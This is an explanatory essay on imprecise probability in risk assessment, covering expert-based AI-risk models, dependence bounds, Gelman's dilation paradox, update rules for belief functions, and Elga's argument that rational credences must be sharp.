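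The SaferAI models are also Bayesian networks, but simple ones in which most variables depend directly on a benchmark score. The Berkeley researchers want to represent more causes, including defences and the conditions in which people use an AI system. In the four-step example, they could add a variable for the attacker's skill, with an arrow to each step. Anyone who doubted the result could see that variable and argue about it.

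Adding arrows to the network means estimating more probabilities. A yes-or-no variable that depends on five others requires 32 conditional probabilities, and one that depends on ten requires 1,024. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be enough data to fill in a complex network. Where data are scarce, they suggest using experts' judgements and weighting each one as if it came from a sample, with a larger sample when the expert is more confident.

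The Berkeley researchers also object that Monte Carlo simulation typically needs established historical data, but the SaferAI models run it within a Bayesian network, mostly on expert estimates. The more important difference between the two proposals is how they treat disagreement among experts. The Berkeley researchers would merge the experts' opinions about a variable into one distribution before entering it in the network, while the SaferAI researchers keep each expert's answers together throughout a round of the simulation.

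Suppose one expert gives a probability of 0.5 for each of the attack's four steps, conditional on success so far, and another gives 0.1. If the analyst averages their answers at each step, she gets 0.3 every time and a final probability of 0.0081. If she first multiplies each expert's answers together, she gets 0.0625 and 0.0001, which average 0.031. These numbers match those for the two groups of attackers, but here the uncertainty is about which expert is right. Averaging step by step ignores that an expert who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about all of them.

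SaferAI's method is better in this respect, but a report that gave only an average of 0.031 would still leave out a 625-fold disagreement. An analyst who used bounds would report 0.0001 to 0.0625. Murray and colleagues do publish full distributions for their scenarios, and these widen as the assumed AI systems become more capable.

They also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 among the nine experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were confident even when their estimates were far from the others'. The simulated experts disagreed less than the humans did, perhaps only because one language model produced all their answers. Their estimates of the increase in total risk were also much lower, in some cases by more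 than a factor of ten.

### What the 2026 workshop said about uncertainty

People from both projects and Lohn, who proposed using belief functions for AI risk, later wrote *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts. They say that most current models assume that their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware escape detection.

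This kind of dependence can remain even when the experts answer every conditional question correctly. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of success at each of four steps could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, with all values equally likely. If the simulation draws the four values separately, the average chance of a successful attack is 0.0081. If AI is equally useful at every step, the four values should be the same in each round of the simulation, and the average is 0.0156. In the SaferAI models, picking one expert per round preserves any tendency that expert has to give high or low estimates throughout, but the simulation still draws the values within a round from separate curves.

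Jackson and colleagues do not conclude that modellers should describe the dependence between every pair of parameters. Five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45, and each pair could need an estimate that nobody can make well. They warn that this added uncertainty may defeat the purpose of modelling the dependence, and count it as a reason to use fewer parameters. Some participants thought detailed models may give a false sense of accuracy when data are poor. They saw value in combining several weak sources of evidence to get at least the order of magnitude. Fréchet's bounds let an analyst leave a dependence unspecified and still get a valid result, although it may be too wide to be useful.

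The workshop paper instead recommends using several models with different assumptions and comparing their results. Agreement should raise confidence, and disagreement should show the modellers which assumptions matter most. However, agreement should raise confidence only a little if all the models treat the steps as independent. The paper also suggests averaging the models, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can weight each model by how well it has predicted the weather, but modellers of AI catastrophes have no such record. Weighting the four single-number models in the table of attackers equally would give 0.054, about three-quarters of which comes from the model with a few professionals. Reporting the range from 0.0081 to 0.16, a form of robust Bayesian analysis, would tell the reader more.

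Jackson and colleagues add that models may give different estimates of a risk and still show the same defence reducing it most. This often happens, but dependence can also change which defence is best. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 0.3 chance of success. One defence cuts the chance at a single step to 0.15, and another cuts it at two steps to 0.2. If the steps are independent, the second defence is slightly better, leaving the attack a 0.0036 chance of success against 0.0041 with the first. If the steps succeed together as often as possible, the first is better, with 0.15 against 0.20.

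The authors think many current estimates are in effect lower bounds, because modellers can cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm. This kind of lower bound differs from a lower probability, which applies to a single event. A total over a few scenarios is a lower bound on the whole risk only if the estimates for those scenarios are not too high.

According to the paper, modellers may need cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates to set a limit on acceptable risk. The figure of 0.0081 would be a poor basis for such a limit because it is the lowest value possible under non-negative dependence. The Fréchet bound of 0.3 is cautious enough but would often be too high to be practical. A regulator could use the intermediate figure of 0.065 if the report stated the judgement behind it, that no later step succeeds more than 60% of the time.

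## Updating on evidence in Gelman's coin and boxing match

In the cyberattack estimate, learning about dependence could only narrow the bounds, but new evidence can also widen them. In 2006 the American statistician Andrew Gelman published a short problem in which updating a set of priors replaces a known probability with total ignorance. Dempster's rule, applied to the same problem, produces a known probability where there had been total ignorance. Gelman called this a paradox of robust Bayesian inference and belief functions.

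The greatest boxer is about to fight the greatest wrestler, and nobody has any idea who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin. Let $X=1$ if the coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, and let $Y=1$ if the boxer wins and 0 otherwise. A witness to both events reports only that $X=Y$, so either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. The problem is to find the probability of heads and the probability that the boxer won, given this report.

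### Three answers

Let $\pi$ be the boxer's chance of winning before the fight, and suppose the coin has no influence on the result. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(X=1\mid X=Y)=\frac{\tfrac12\pi}{\tfrac12\pi+\tfrac12(1-\pi)}=\pi.$$

The probability that the boxer won is also $\pi$, because, given the evidence, the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either fighter sets $\pi$ at 1/2, and both probabilities stay at 1/2. If she had thought the boxer a 70% favourite, the probability of heads would have risen to 70%.

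An analyst who uses a set of priors and knows nothing about the fight allows every value of $\pi$ from 0 to 1. All her priors give heads a probability of exactly 1/2 before the witness speaks, but afterwards their probabilities for heads cover every value from 0 to 1. If the witness had reported that the results differed, the probability of heads would have been $1-\pi$, which also runs from 0 to 1. So she can predict that she will lose all her knowledge of the coin whichever report she hears.

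With belief functions, the fair coin puts a mass of 0.5 on the set {heads and boxer, heads and wrestler} and 0.5 on {tails and boxer, tails and wrestler}. The witness's report puts a mass of 1 on {heads and boxer, tails and wrestler}. Dempster's rule intersects these sets, leaving 0.5 on "heads and boxer" and 0.5 on "tails and wrestler", with no conflict. The coin stays at 1/2, as it should. But belief and plausibility for the boxer go from 0 and 1, which represent complete ignorance, to exactly 1/2 each, although the analyst has only compared the fight with a coin. They would also both be 1/2 if the witness had said that the results differed.

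### When bounds dilate

Observations dilate an event if its bounds become wider whichever observation occurs. Gong and Meng, in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, trace the discovery to I. J. Good in 1974 and the first thorough study to Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman in 1993. In the strict form of their definition, the possible observations dilate an event $A$ if, for every observation $E$,

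$$\underline{P}(A\mid E)<\underline{P}(A)\le\overline{P}(A)<\overline{P}(A\mid E).$$

This cannot happen with a single prior. The probability of an event before an observation is the average of its possible probabilities afterwards, weighted by how likely each observation is, so if one report raises it, another must lower it. The same is true of each prior in the analyst's set. If $\pi$ is 0.9, the chance of heads becomes 0.9 after one report and 0.1 after the other, and the average is still 1/2. A reader who sees only the bounds, "0 to 1" after both reports, cannot tell that a high value after one goes with a low value after the other.

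Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved that dilation requires the set to contain at least one distribution under which the event and the observation are independent. For the coin, that distribution has $\pi$ = 1/2. To see why the condition is needed, suppose every member of the set took the report as evidence for heads. Each member's probability would then rise above its old value, which was no lower than the old lower bound, so the lower bound would rise as well. For the interval to widen at both ends, some members must take the report as evidence for heads and others as evidence against. If the set is convex, a member that takes it as neither lies somewhere between them. Dilation therefore occurs only when the analyst does not know which way the evidence points. (The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If all the members treat the two as independent, nothing changes.)

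### Can free evidence be bad?

Good had proved in 1967 that a Bayesian never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she decides. Suppose she can choose among several actions $a$, and the evidence will turn out to be one of $E_1, E_2,\dots$ Writing $U$ for expected utility,

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_a U(a\mid E_k)\ \ge\ \max_a\sum_k P(E_k)\,U(a\mid E_k).$$

The left side is the value of deciding after she sees the evidence, and the right side is the value of deciding now. The left side can't be smaller, because after each result she can still take the action that is best on average, and she may find a better one.

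Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, test this result on sets of priors with an example about two urns. Someone will toss a fair coin to choose an urn and then draw a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 units if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. If one urn holds eight black marbles and two white, and the other holds two black and eight white, the bet is worth 1 unit on average. If the bettor first learns which urn was chosen, she can take the bet on the first urn, where it is worth 2.2 units, and decline it on the second. This strategy is worth 1.1 units on average, so the information is worth 0.1.

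Now suppose she knows only that each urn holds ten marbles and that the two together hold ten black and ten white. The chance of black is still exactly 1/2, and the bet is still worth 1. But when she learns which urn the coin toss selected, the chance of black dilates to the range from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. If she follows Γ-maximin, the cautious rule of choosing the option with the highest minimum expected utility, she will decline the bet on either urn and get 0. She can see this in advance, so she would pay any amount below 1 unit to avoid learning which urn it is.

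By contrast, a Bayesian who thought every arrangement of the marbles was as likely as its mirror image would take the bet on either urn. The information would be worth nothing to her, but she would not pay to avoid it.

Bradley and Steele compare the set of priors to a committee. A member who believes that all the black marbles are in the first urn wants to know which urn it is, since she would bet if it is the first and decline if it is the second, for an average of 1.5. A member who believes the opposite wants to know for the same reason. By Good's theorem, no member would refuse the information if she made the later choice alone. But the committee makes that choice, and under Γ-maximin it always declines the bet.

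Bradley and Steele propose a different decision rule, maximality, which rules out an option only if some other option is better according to every prior in the set. Once the urn is known, maximality allows both betting and declining, so the first committee member can value the information at −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on what the committee does. Paying a small price $\delta$ to avoid the information is worth $1-\delta$. Neither option is certain to be better, so she can accept or refuse the information. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never rules out accepting free evidence, because each member's own best plan is always among those the committee might follow. However, the rule may also allow a person to pay to avoid the evidence. They argue that no plausible decision rule for sets of priors does better.

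This guarantee is rather weak. It supports running a free safety test, but it doesn't rule out paying to have the test cancelled, which a Bayesian would condemn. Molinari (2023) offers some further support in *Trust the Evidence*. He proves that, under a technical condition, people with sets of priors defer in a defined sense to their better-informed selves, and he suggests that this is one way they value evidence. But someone who uses Γ-maximin can respect the opinion she would hold after a test and still choose to avoid the test.

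Good's theorem assumes that learning leaves the value of every outcome unchanged, so it doesn't apply when finding out who the murderer is would spoil *Murder on the Orient Express* for someone about to read it. The theorem also concerns what the Bayesian expects under her own prior, so if that prior is badly wrong, the evidence may still lead her to a worse choice.

### Where each rule goes wrong

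The set of priors and Dempster's rule fail in opposite ways in Gelman's problem. Gong and Meng compare three rules to find out how general this is. The generalised Bayes rule, which produced the dilation of the coin, updates every distribution in the set and gives the smallest and largest results. Dempster's rule keeps every mass compatible with the evidence. The geometric rule keeps only masses on sets that lie wholly inside the evidence, and rescales them. It gives no answer to Gelman's problem, because neither of the coin's two masses lies wholly inside "the results were the same".

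When the bounds narrow whatever is observed, Gong and Meng call it contraction, the opposite of dilation. They find it no less suspicious than dilation, because if every possible report would exclude the same values, the analyst could have excluded them without hearing any report. Dempster's rule causes contraction for the boxer, as it did for Paul's belief in winning in Pearl's sandwich story.

Pearl's three prisoners problem reveals a worse fault. In Gong and Meng's version, one of the three, chosen at random, will be paroled, and the guard tells the first prisoner the name of another who will not. Let $\delta$ be the chance that the guard names the second prisoner if the first will be paroled. Once the guard names the second prisoner, the first's chance of parole is $\delta/(1+\delta)$, so the bounds are again 0 and 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, as if $\delta$ were 1, and the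 geometric rule gives 0, as if $\delta$ were 0. By symmetry, each rule gives the same answer if the guard names the third prisoner. Dempster's rule therefore requires the guard, when the first prisoner will be paroled, to be certain to name the second and also certain to name the third, while the geometric rule requires him to be certain to name neither.

This exposes anyone who bets by these rules to a sure loss. Before the guard speaks, the first prisoner values a ticket that pays 1 euro if he is paroled at 1/3 of a euro, so he will sell one for 0.34 euros. After any answer, he values it at 1/2 under Dempster's rule, so he will buy it back for 0.49 euros. He loses 0.15 euros whatever happens. Under the geometric rule, he would lose by buying first and selling later.

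The last two rows of the table come from Gong and Meng's invented poll, set before the 2016 US presidential election. Its two questions are whether people will vote for Clinton or Trump and whether they are Democrats or Republicans. In the first version, 20% of people answer neither question, and each of the eight other patterns of full or partial answers accounts for 10%. In the second version, everyone answers at least one question, and each of the eight patterns accounts for 12.5%. The analyst then learns a voter's party, and the resulting numbers are the same for either party.

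| Event | Before | Generalised Bayes | Dempster | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin lands heads | 0.5 | 0 to 1, dilation | 0.5 | No answer |
| Boxer wins | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5, contraction | No answer |
| First prisoner gets parole | 0.33 | 0 to 0.5, dilation | 0.5, sure loss | 0, sure loss |
| Vote for Clinton, 20% silent | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.17 to 0.83, dilation | 0.29 to 0.71, dilation | 0.33 to 0.67, contraction |
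| Vote for Clinton, all answer something | 0.38 to 0.63 | 0.25 to 0.75, dilation | 0.40 to 0.60, contraction | 0.33 to 0.67, dilation |

The poll shows that dilation can occur without a vacuous prior, and how the generalised Bayes rule produces such wide bounds. To reach 83% support for Clinton among Democrats in the first version, everyone who could be a Democrat voting for Clinton must be one, and every Trump voter who gave no party must be a Republican. To reach 83% among Republicans, many of the same silent people would have to be Republicans. Either figure is possible, but they cannot both be true. Gong and Meng describe this as a form of overfitting, because the rule uses a different distribution for each limit and each observation. An analyst who knew from elsewhere that Democrats favour Clinton would know which way the evidence points and avoid the dilation.

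Gong and Meng prove that the pattern in the table holds for a wide class of lower probabilities that includes belief functions. The generalised Bayes rule never contracts and never causes a sure loss, but its intervals always contain those of the other two rules. When there are two possible observations and Dempster's rule dilates an event, the geometric rule contracts it, and vice versa. Neither the generalised Bayes rule nor the geometric rule can narrow a vacuous interval, whatever the evidence. None of the three rules both avoids sure loss and allows learning from complete ignorance, though both seem basic requirements.

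This is a substantial point for the Bayesians, because a single prior leaves only one rule to use, and that rule neither dilates nor causes a sure loss. But the analyst must supply the missing number, such as the guard's preference, for which 1/2 is no better supported than any other value. She doesn't always need it, however. If the first prisoner could exchange fates with the third after the guard named the second, he should, because for every value of $\delta$ his own chance of survival is at most 1/2 and the third prisoner's is at least 1/2. All three rules lead to the same decision.

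### What the witness meant

The most direct defence of the wide interval is that the report changed what the analyst knows about the coin. Before the report, the analyst had only the behaviour of fair coins to go on. The report added that the coin landed heads exactly when the boxer won, so somebody who knew that the boxer was a 99% favourite would rightly put the probability of heads at 99%. An analyst who doesn't know whether the boxer was a favourite or an outsider can't say whether the report makes heads more or less likely.

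Gong and Meng make the same point with a more practical example, a clinical trial. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, will receive different treatments, assigned by a random draw. By symmetry, the chance that Oreta improves more is 1/2. Once the doctors learn who received which treatment, the question becomes which treatment works better, and if they know nothing about that, the bounds run from 0 to 1. This dilation seems reasonable, because the earlier 1/2 came from the random draw, whose result is now known, and not from any medical knowledge.

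Whether the wide interval is a problem also depends on what it represents. If it estimates a true probability, evidence that is certain to widen it defeats the purpose of collecting evidence. If its limits are Walley's buying and selling prices, a wider gap only means that the analyst stops trading, which can protect her from losses. Suppose that after the report she still buys and sells tickets on heads at 0.5, and the other party follows boxing. He will buy when the boxer was the favourite and sell when the boxer was not, so she will lose on average. This defence is less useful to the owner of the relief valve, who has no such opponent and has to choose.

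Dempster's answer can also be defended, because Gong and Meng point out that the witness could have meant two things. He may have seen both events and noticed that the results happened to match, in which case the generalised Bayes rule handles the report properly. Or he may have known that the coin decides the fight, with heads guaranteeing a win for the boxer. The boxer's chance of winning is then the same as the coin's chance of heads, 1/2, which is Dempster's answer. Gong and Meng connect this to Shafer's argument that interpreting new information properly requires a protocol, meaning an account of what else the person might have been told. Most people would take the report in the first sense, in which Dempster's rule gives the wrong answer. A risk analyst who uses the rule has to check which kind of link the evidence describes, because the masses alone do not show it.

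In 2011, Gelman published a letter from a reader, Mike Grosskopf, in *The boxer, the wrestler, and the coin flip, again*. Grosskopf did not see why the report that the coin and the fight matched should weaken what we know about the coin. He separated the question of who won the fight from the question of what the boxer's chance $\pi$ of winning had been beforehand. If all values of $\pi$ are equally likely at the start, the probability that the boxer won stays at 1/2 after the report, as does the probability of heads. We also learn nothing about $\pi$ from the report, because the coin and the fight match with probability 1/2 whatever $\pi$ is.

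His second example replaces the coin with something certain. If we hear that the boxer won as surely as the sun will rise tomorrow, we know the result but still don't know whether he was a strong favourite or a lucky outsider. The probability density of $\pi$ changes from flat to $2\pi$, so there is a 75% chance that he had been the favourite.

Gelman left the discussion to his readers, adding that he had come up with the example around 1988 in talks with Augustine Kong. One reader suggested averaging over $\pi$, and Grosskopf agreed that this was roughly what he meant. This is a correct but ordinary Bayesian calculation. It gives heads a probability of 1/2 only because the flat distribution of $\pi$ has an average of 1/2, and an analyst uses a set of priors because she has no grounds for choosing that distribution or any other. The distinction is still useful to her, because the interval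 from 0 to 1 then contains the chance of heads under each assumption about the boxer and does not imply that the coin might have been biased.

### Wide priors instead of vacuous ones

Gelman's problem is extreme because it allows $\pi$, the boxer's chance of winning, to be 0 or 1. Suppose the analyst knows a little about fighting and puts $\pi$ between 0.4 and 0.7. The chance of heads then becomes 0.4 to 0.7 if the results match and 0.3 to 0.6 if they differ, so there is still dilation, but to a much narrower interval. If she puts $\pi$ between 0.6 and 0.9, there is no dilation, because a match moves the chance of heads to between 0.6 and 0.9 and a difference moves it to between 0.1 and 0.4. For a fair coin, dilation occurs only if the interval for the boxer has 1/2 inside it.

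The witness's reliability also matters. If he is right 80% of the time, whatever the results were, the interval for heads is only 60% as wide as the interval for the boxer winning. Even with a vacuous prior on the fight, the interval for heads is 0.2 to 0.8.

The same structure can arise in risk assessment. Suppose a plant has an old valve that is sound with probability 0.9, and a new one of a different design. A test can show only whether the two valves are in the same condition, both sound or both faulty. If $\pi$ is the chance that the new valve is sound, and the valves are independent, a result of "same" changes the old valve's probability of being sound to

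$$\frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi)}.$$

| Chance that the new valve is sound | Old valve sound, after "same" | Old valve sound, after "different" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 exactly | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.86 to 0.95 | 0.79 to 0.93 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.50 to 0.99 | 0.50 to 0.99 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

In the last row, one ambiguous test removes everything the owner knew about the old valve. This happens because the vacuous prior includes a probability of 1 that the new valve is faulty, and anyone who held that probability would have to conclude from "same" that the old valve is faulty too. Few engineers would hold that opinion about a valve they had decided to install. O'Hagan's objection that nobody knows only a range is especially strong when the range is 0 to 1.

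The third row shows that the paradox also arises with priors that are not vacuous. An engineer who has never seen the design in service could plausibly give a range of 0.1 to 0.9. Suppose a safety rule closes the plant whenever the lower probability that the valve is sound falls below 0.8. The owner can keep operating before the test but must close after either result, so he would have good reason not to run it. The Bayesian who starts at 0.5 avoids this problem because her probability that the valve is sound stays at 0.9 after either result, although she would get a different answer if she started at 0.2.

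The owner can remedy this by finding out more about the new valve. If its test records put the chance that it is sound between 0.7 and 0.9, a result of "same" raises the chance that the old valve is sound to between 0.95 and 0.99, and the test becomes worth running. Gong and Meng recommend treating dilation as a warning that something is missing from the model. The bounds provide that warning, which the Bayesian's unchanged 0.9 does not, but under a safety rule that uses only the lower bound, the plant will be closed before anybody has looked for the missing information.

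## Choosing between options in Elga's two bets and a release decision

The plant with the two valves had to close after either test result because its safety rule used only the lower probability. A different rule could have let it stay open with the same bounds, so an analyst who reports bounds also has to say how to make decisions with them. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no acceptable rule exists, and that a perfectly rational person would therefore have a precise probability for everything.

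Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, begins with a case in which a precise probability seems out of place. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. Nothing in this evidence favours a 54% probability that the next object will be toothpaste over an 18% probability, and a range such as 10% to 80% seems to reflect the evidence better. Elga argues that a rational person still needs a single number in order to act sensibly. He doesn't claim that the evidence picks out one correct number, and two rational people could hold different ones, so his argument doesn't help in choosing a prior.

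### Two bets with a certain profit

Let $H$ be the statement that it will rain tomorrow. A bookmaker offers you two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A: you lose 10 dollars if $H$ is true and win 15 if it is false.
- Bet B: you win 15 dollars if $H$ is true and lose 10 if it is false.

You know in advance that both offers are coming, and your opinion about the rain will not change in between. You care only about money, and every dollar matters equally to you. If you accept both bets, you win one and lose the other, so you gain 5 dollars whatever the weather. You don't have to accept both, since someone who is nearly sure of rain would expect to gain more from B alone. But if you refuse both, you give up a certain 5 dollars and get nothing. Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational person would refuse both.

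If your probability for $H$ is $p$, the expected values of the bets are

$$A:\ 15-25p,\qquad B:\ 25p-10.$$

You would refuse A only if $p$ were at least 0.6, and B only if it were at most 0.4. No number meets both conditions, so nobody with a precise probability refuses both bets.

Suppose your probability for $H$ is the whole range from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A is worth anything from −5 to 12.5 dollars, and bet B anything from −7.5 to 10. Either bet could be good or bad, so you may well refuse both if you judge each on its own.

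A narrower range doesn't remove the problem. For someone with a range of 0.45 to 0.55, the bookmaker can offer bets that win 13 dollars or lose 12. Bet A has an expected loss at probabilities above 0.52, and bet B has one at probabilities below 0.48, but the two together still guarantee a profit of 1 dollar.

### Rules for choosing with bounds

Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* sets out the main rules that supporters of imprecise probability have proposed. One is Γ-maximin, the worst-case rule from the urn example. With the range of 0.1 to 0.8, someone following this rule refuses bet A when it is offered alone, because its lowest expected value is −5 and refusing gives 0. They refuse bet B, offered alone, for the same reason.

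Three other rules only exclude options, so they may leave several to choose from.

- Interval dominance excludes an option if even its highest expected utility is below the lowest expected utility of some alternative.
- Maximality, also familiar from the urn example, excludes an option if some alternative is better under every distribution in the credal set.
- E-admissibility excludes an option unless at least one distribution in the set makes it at least as good as every alternative.

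As Chandler explains, E-admissibility is the strictest of these three rules and interval dominance the most lenient. Under all three, you may accept or refuse a single bet.

The Hurwicz rule scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best expected utilities, with weight $w$ on the worst. A weight of 1 gives Γ-maximin, and lower weights give a more optimistic rule. Bet A scores $12.5-17.5w$, so the rule accepts it on its own if $w$ is below 5/7. Bet B scores $10-17.5w$, so the rule accepts it on its own if $w$ is below 4/7.

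### Elga's case against each escape

Rules that leave each bet optional seem to allow a person to refuse both, and Elga rejects them for that reason. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who defended a rule of this kind, accepted the consequence. He thought a person need not use the same probability in two different decisions. Elga admits he has no further argument against this, and asks readers to imagine someone knowingly passing up the 5 dollars.

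A stricter rule could avoid the problem by requiring people to bet as if they had a precise probability. The midpoint rule treats a range of 0.1 to 0.8 as 0.45, so a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague to support a probability of 0.45, it is also too vague to support a price of $45. Lennertz (2022) asks how the number used in rules like this differs from the person's precise probability.

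Another fault of the midpoint rule is that people who follow it may not bet like anyone with a precise probability. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) credits this objection to the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose one of three horses will win a race, and a bettor's probability range for each is 0 to 1. She values a ticket that pays 1 euro if a given horse wins at 0.50 euros, so she would buy all three tickets for 1.50 euros and collect only 1. The Hurwicz rule with a weight of 1/2 gives these tickets the same values.

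Elga then considers three ways to link the two decisions. In one, refusing bet A narrows your range to between 0.6 and 0.8, and you then accept B. But a choice is not evidence about the weather. If it were, putting on a rain poncho should make you confident of rain.

Another proposal is that when you refuse A, you plan to accept B and then follow the plan. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has refused A and is now offered B. In another, the bookmaker has offered her only B. Accepting B would win her 15 dollars or lose her 10 in both situations, and her opinion about the rain is the same, so he argues that rationality can't require her to accept B in one and leave her free to refuse it in the other. He says a bare rule against breaking plans makes no more sense than a rule against breaking mirrors. Sally would have a reason to keep to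 her plan if breaking it upset her, but by assumption it doesn't.

On the last proposal, each refusal is rational but the sequence of two refusals is not. Elga uses the Sally example against this too, because refusing B would complete an irrational sequence in one situation but not in the other.

The example of Sally relies on the sound principle that people should ignore costs and choices they can no longer change, but it also assumes that a plan cannot itself be a reason to act. Some philosophers deny this because people who keep to their plans often get more of what they want, as Sally would.

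### Looking ahead to the second bet

A person who follows Γ-maximin would refuse each bet on its own, but she will accept both if she looks ahead. If she has already accepted A, she will accept B, because that guarantees her a profit of 5 dollars, while refusing leaves her with A alone, whose worst value is −5. If she has refused A, she will refuse B as well, because its worst value is −7.5. When the bookmaker offers A, she is in effect choosing between 5 dollars and nothing, so she accepts.

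Elga originally claimed that this rule could permit a person to refuse both bets. In the errata, he accepts that he was wrong and that his argument does not refute the rule. He now objects that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, as in the urn example.

The Hurwicz rule also passes if the bettor looks ahead. She accepts A and refuses B if her weight on the worst case is below 3/7, and accepts both if it is higher.

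| Rule, with $H$ between 0.1 and 0.8 | Only one bet on offer | Both bets, looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | Refuses it | Accepts both |
| Hurwicz | Depends on the weight | Accepts A, and B too if $w$ is above 3/7 |
| E-admissibility | Permits either choice | May refuse both |
| Maximality | Permits either choice | May refuse both |
| Interval dominance | Permits either choice | May refuse both |

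Chandler proves that a bettor who follows Γ-maximin never refuses both bets, whatever her range of probabilities, if she knows her own credal set and is certain that she will choose rationally later, keep the same opinion and remember what she did. He also proves that the last three rules in the table can permit her to refuse both even under these conditions. Suppose she thinks she is as likely to accept B as to refuse it, whether or not she accepts A. If the probability of rain is 0.8, accepting A is worth 0 on average and refusing it is worth 5, so E-admissibility permits her to refuse A. When she later considers B, refusing is better if the probability is 0.1, so the rule permits her to refuse B too.

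This is possible because she never chooses between accepting both bets and refusing both. Chandler uses this to show that Elga's premise does not follow from the principle that nobody should choose an option when another available one is certain to be better. He thinks Elga has given no reason to hold people to the premise when they are unsure how they will choose later. But his appendix also shows an advantage for the Bayesian: someone with a precise probability does not need to know how she will choose later to avoid refusing both bets, provided her probability for $H$ stays the same.

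### Choosing a whole plan

Another reply is that a person who knows both bets are coming should choose among four plans: A alone, B alone, both, or neither. Readers of Elga's paper debated this reply online in July 2026. One gave the example of a sports match between two unfamiliar teams. He would refuse to bet on either team alone at odds of two to one, but he would bet on both at those odds for a certain profit.

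If the bettor has to commit to a plan at the start, all the rules in the table give Elga's answer. Accepting both bets is worth 5 dollars under every distribution and accepting neither is worth 0, so even interval dominance excludes accepting neither.

But the bookmaker offers the bets one at a time. A bettor may plan to take only B, refuse A, and then find that B by itself is worth anywhere from −7.5 to 10 dollars, so her rule again permits her to refuse. Elga would ask why her earlier plan should matter now. The reader in the debate answered that a rational person doesn't change her mind without new information. This reasonable answer is the planning proposal that the example of Sally challenges.

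It therefore matters whether people can commit to a plan. A company can sign a contract for both bets, and a regulator can publish a policy that is hard to abandon. Unlike Sally, they would then face consequences for breaking the plan. Elga's objection still applies to an individual who has made no such commitment.

### Six doors

Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, tries to repair E-admissibility without asking people to honour past plans. He notes that Sally's example rules out looking back at A when deciding about B, but not looking ahead to B when deciding about A. If she refuses A, she may later refuse B and end up with nothing. If she accepts A, she ends up with either A alone or both, each of which has support from some probability in her range. Under his rule, she must choose an action that guarantees an acceptable sequence whenever one exists,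 so she accepts A.

The rule leaves her free to accept or reject B, and it reduces to ordinary expected utility if she has a precise probability. Sud proves that it works for any series of two-way choices between bets on the same statement. He then constructs a game show in which it fails. Michael chooses one of doors 1 to 3, then one of doors 4 to 6. The prizes depend on a statement $q$ about which he knows nothing, so his probability range is 0 to 1. Each cell of the table gives his total in dollars if $q$ is true, then if it is false.

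| | Door 4 | Door 5 | Door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 13 or 1 | 5 or 9 | 11 or 7 |
| Door 2 | 9 or 6 | 1 or 14 | 7 or 12 |
| Door 3 | 12 or 3 | 4 or 11 | 10 or 9 |

Whether $q$ is true or false, doors 1 and 5 together are worse than doors 2 and 6, doors 2 and 4 are worse than doors 1 and 6, and doors 3 and 5 are worse than doors 2 and 6. E-admissibility permits all three of the later doors, because door 4 is best if $q$ is very likely, door 5 if it is very unlikely, and door 6 in between. So whichever door Michael opens first, his later choice could leave him with one of the three worse pairs.

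Someone with a precise probability for $q$ never ends up with a bad pair, because the same probability guides both choices. Γ-maximin also avoids a bad pair here, since it leads Michael to doors 3 and 6, which pay at least 9 dollars. The puzzle is therefore a problem only for the permissive rules, but most supporters of imprecise probability prefer those rules because they seem to express doubt most faithfully.

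In a simpler variant, which Sud credits to the philosopher Seamus Bradley, a person cannot rank two bets. She adds a small bonus to one, then chooses between them. A permissive rule lets her take the bet without the bonus, although she could have added the bonus to that bet instead. A company could make the same mistake by paying for extra safety work on one of two systems and then releasing the other.

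### Predicting and changing your own choices

To look ahead, a person must be able to predict what she will do. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, argues that people with imprecise probabilities cannot do this. Suppose a ticket pays 1 dollar if it rains in London at midday on some distant date. You would buy it for 1 cent and refuse it at 99 cents. At 45 cents you might hesitate and then decide on a whim, and you could easily have decided the other way, or do so five minutes later.

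Mahtani treats this instability as a typical sign of an imprecise probability. It affects bet B too. If you have refused A, accepting B is like buying 25 of these tickets at 40 cents each, and 0.40 is well inside the range from 0.1 to 0.8. So you can't tell in advance what you will do, and the calculation that saved Γ-maximin can't be done without knowing that. She thinks the planning and sequence proposals handle unstable choices better, although the example of Sally is still a problem for them.

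Mahtani also sees a problem with the view that rational people always bet by a precise probability, since it implies that everyone who hesitates over the ticket is irrational. Bayesians often reply that they are describing an ideal that nobody reaches. But Mahtani argues that refusing both bets is plainly foolish by everyday standards, and that an ideal ordinary people don't meet cannot explain why they would avoid refusing both.

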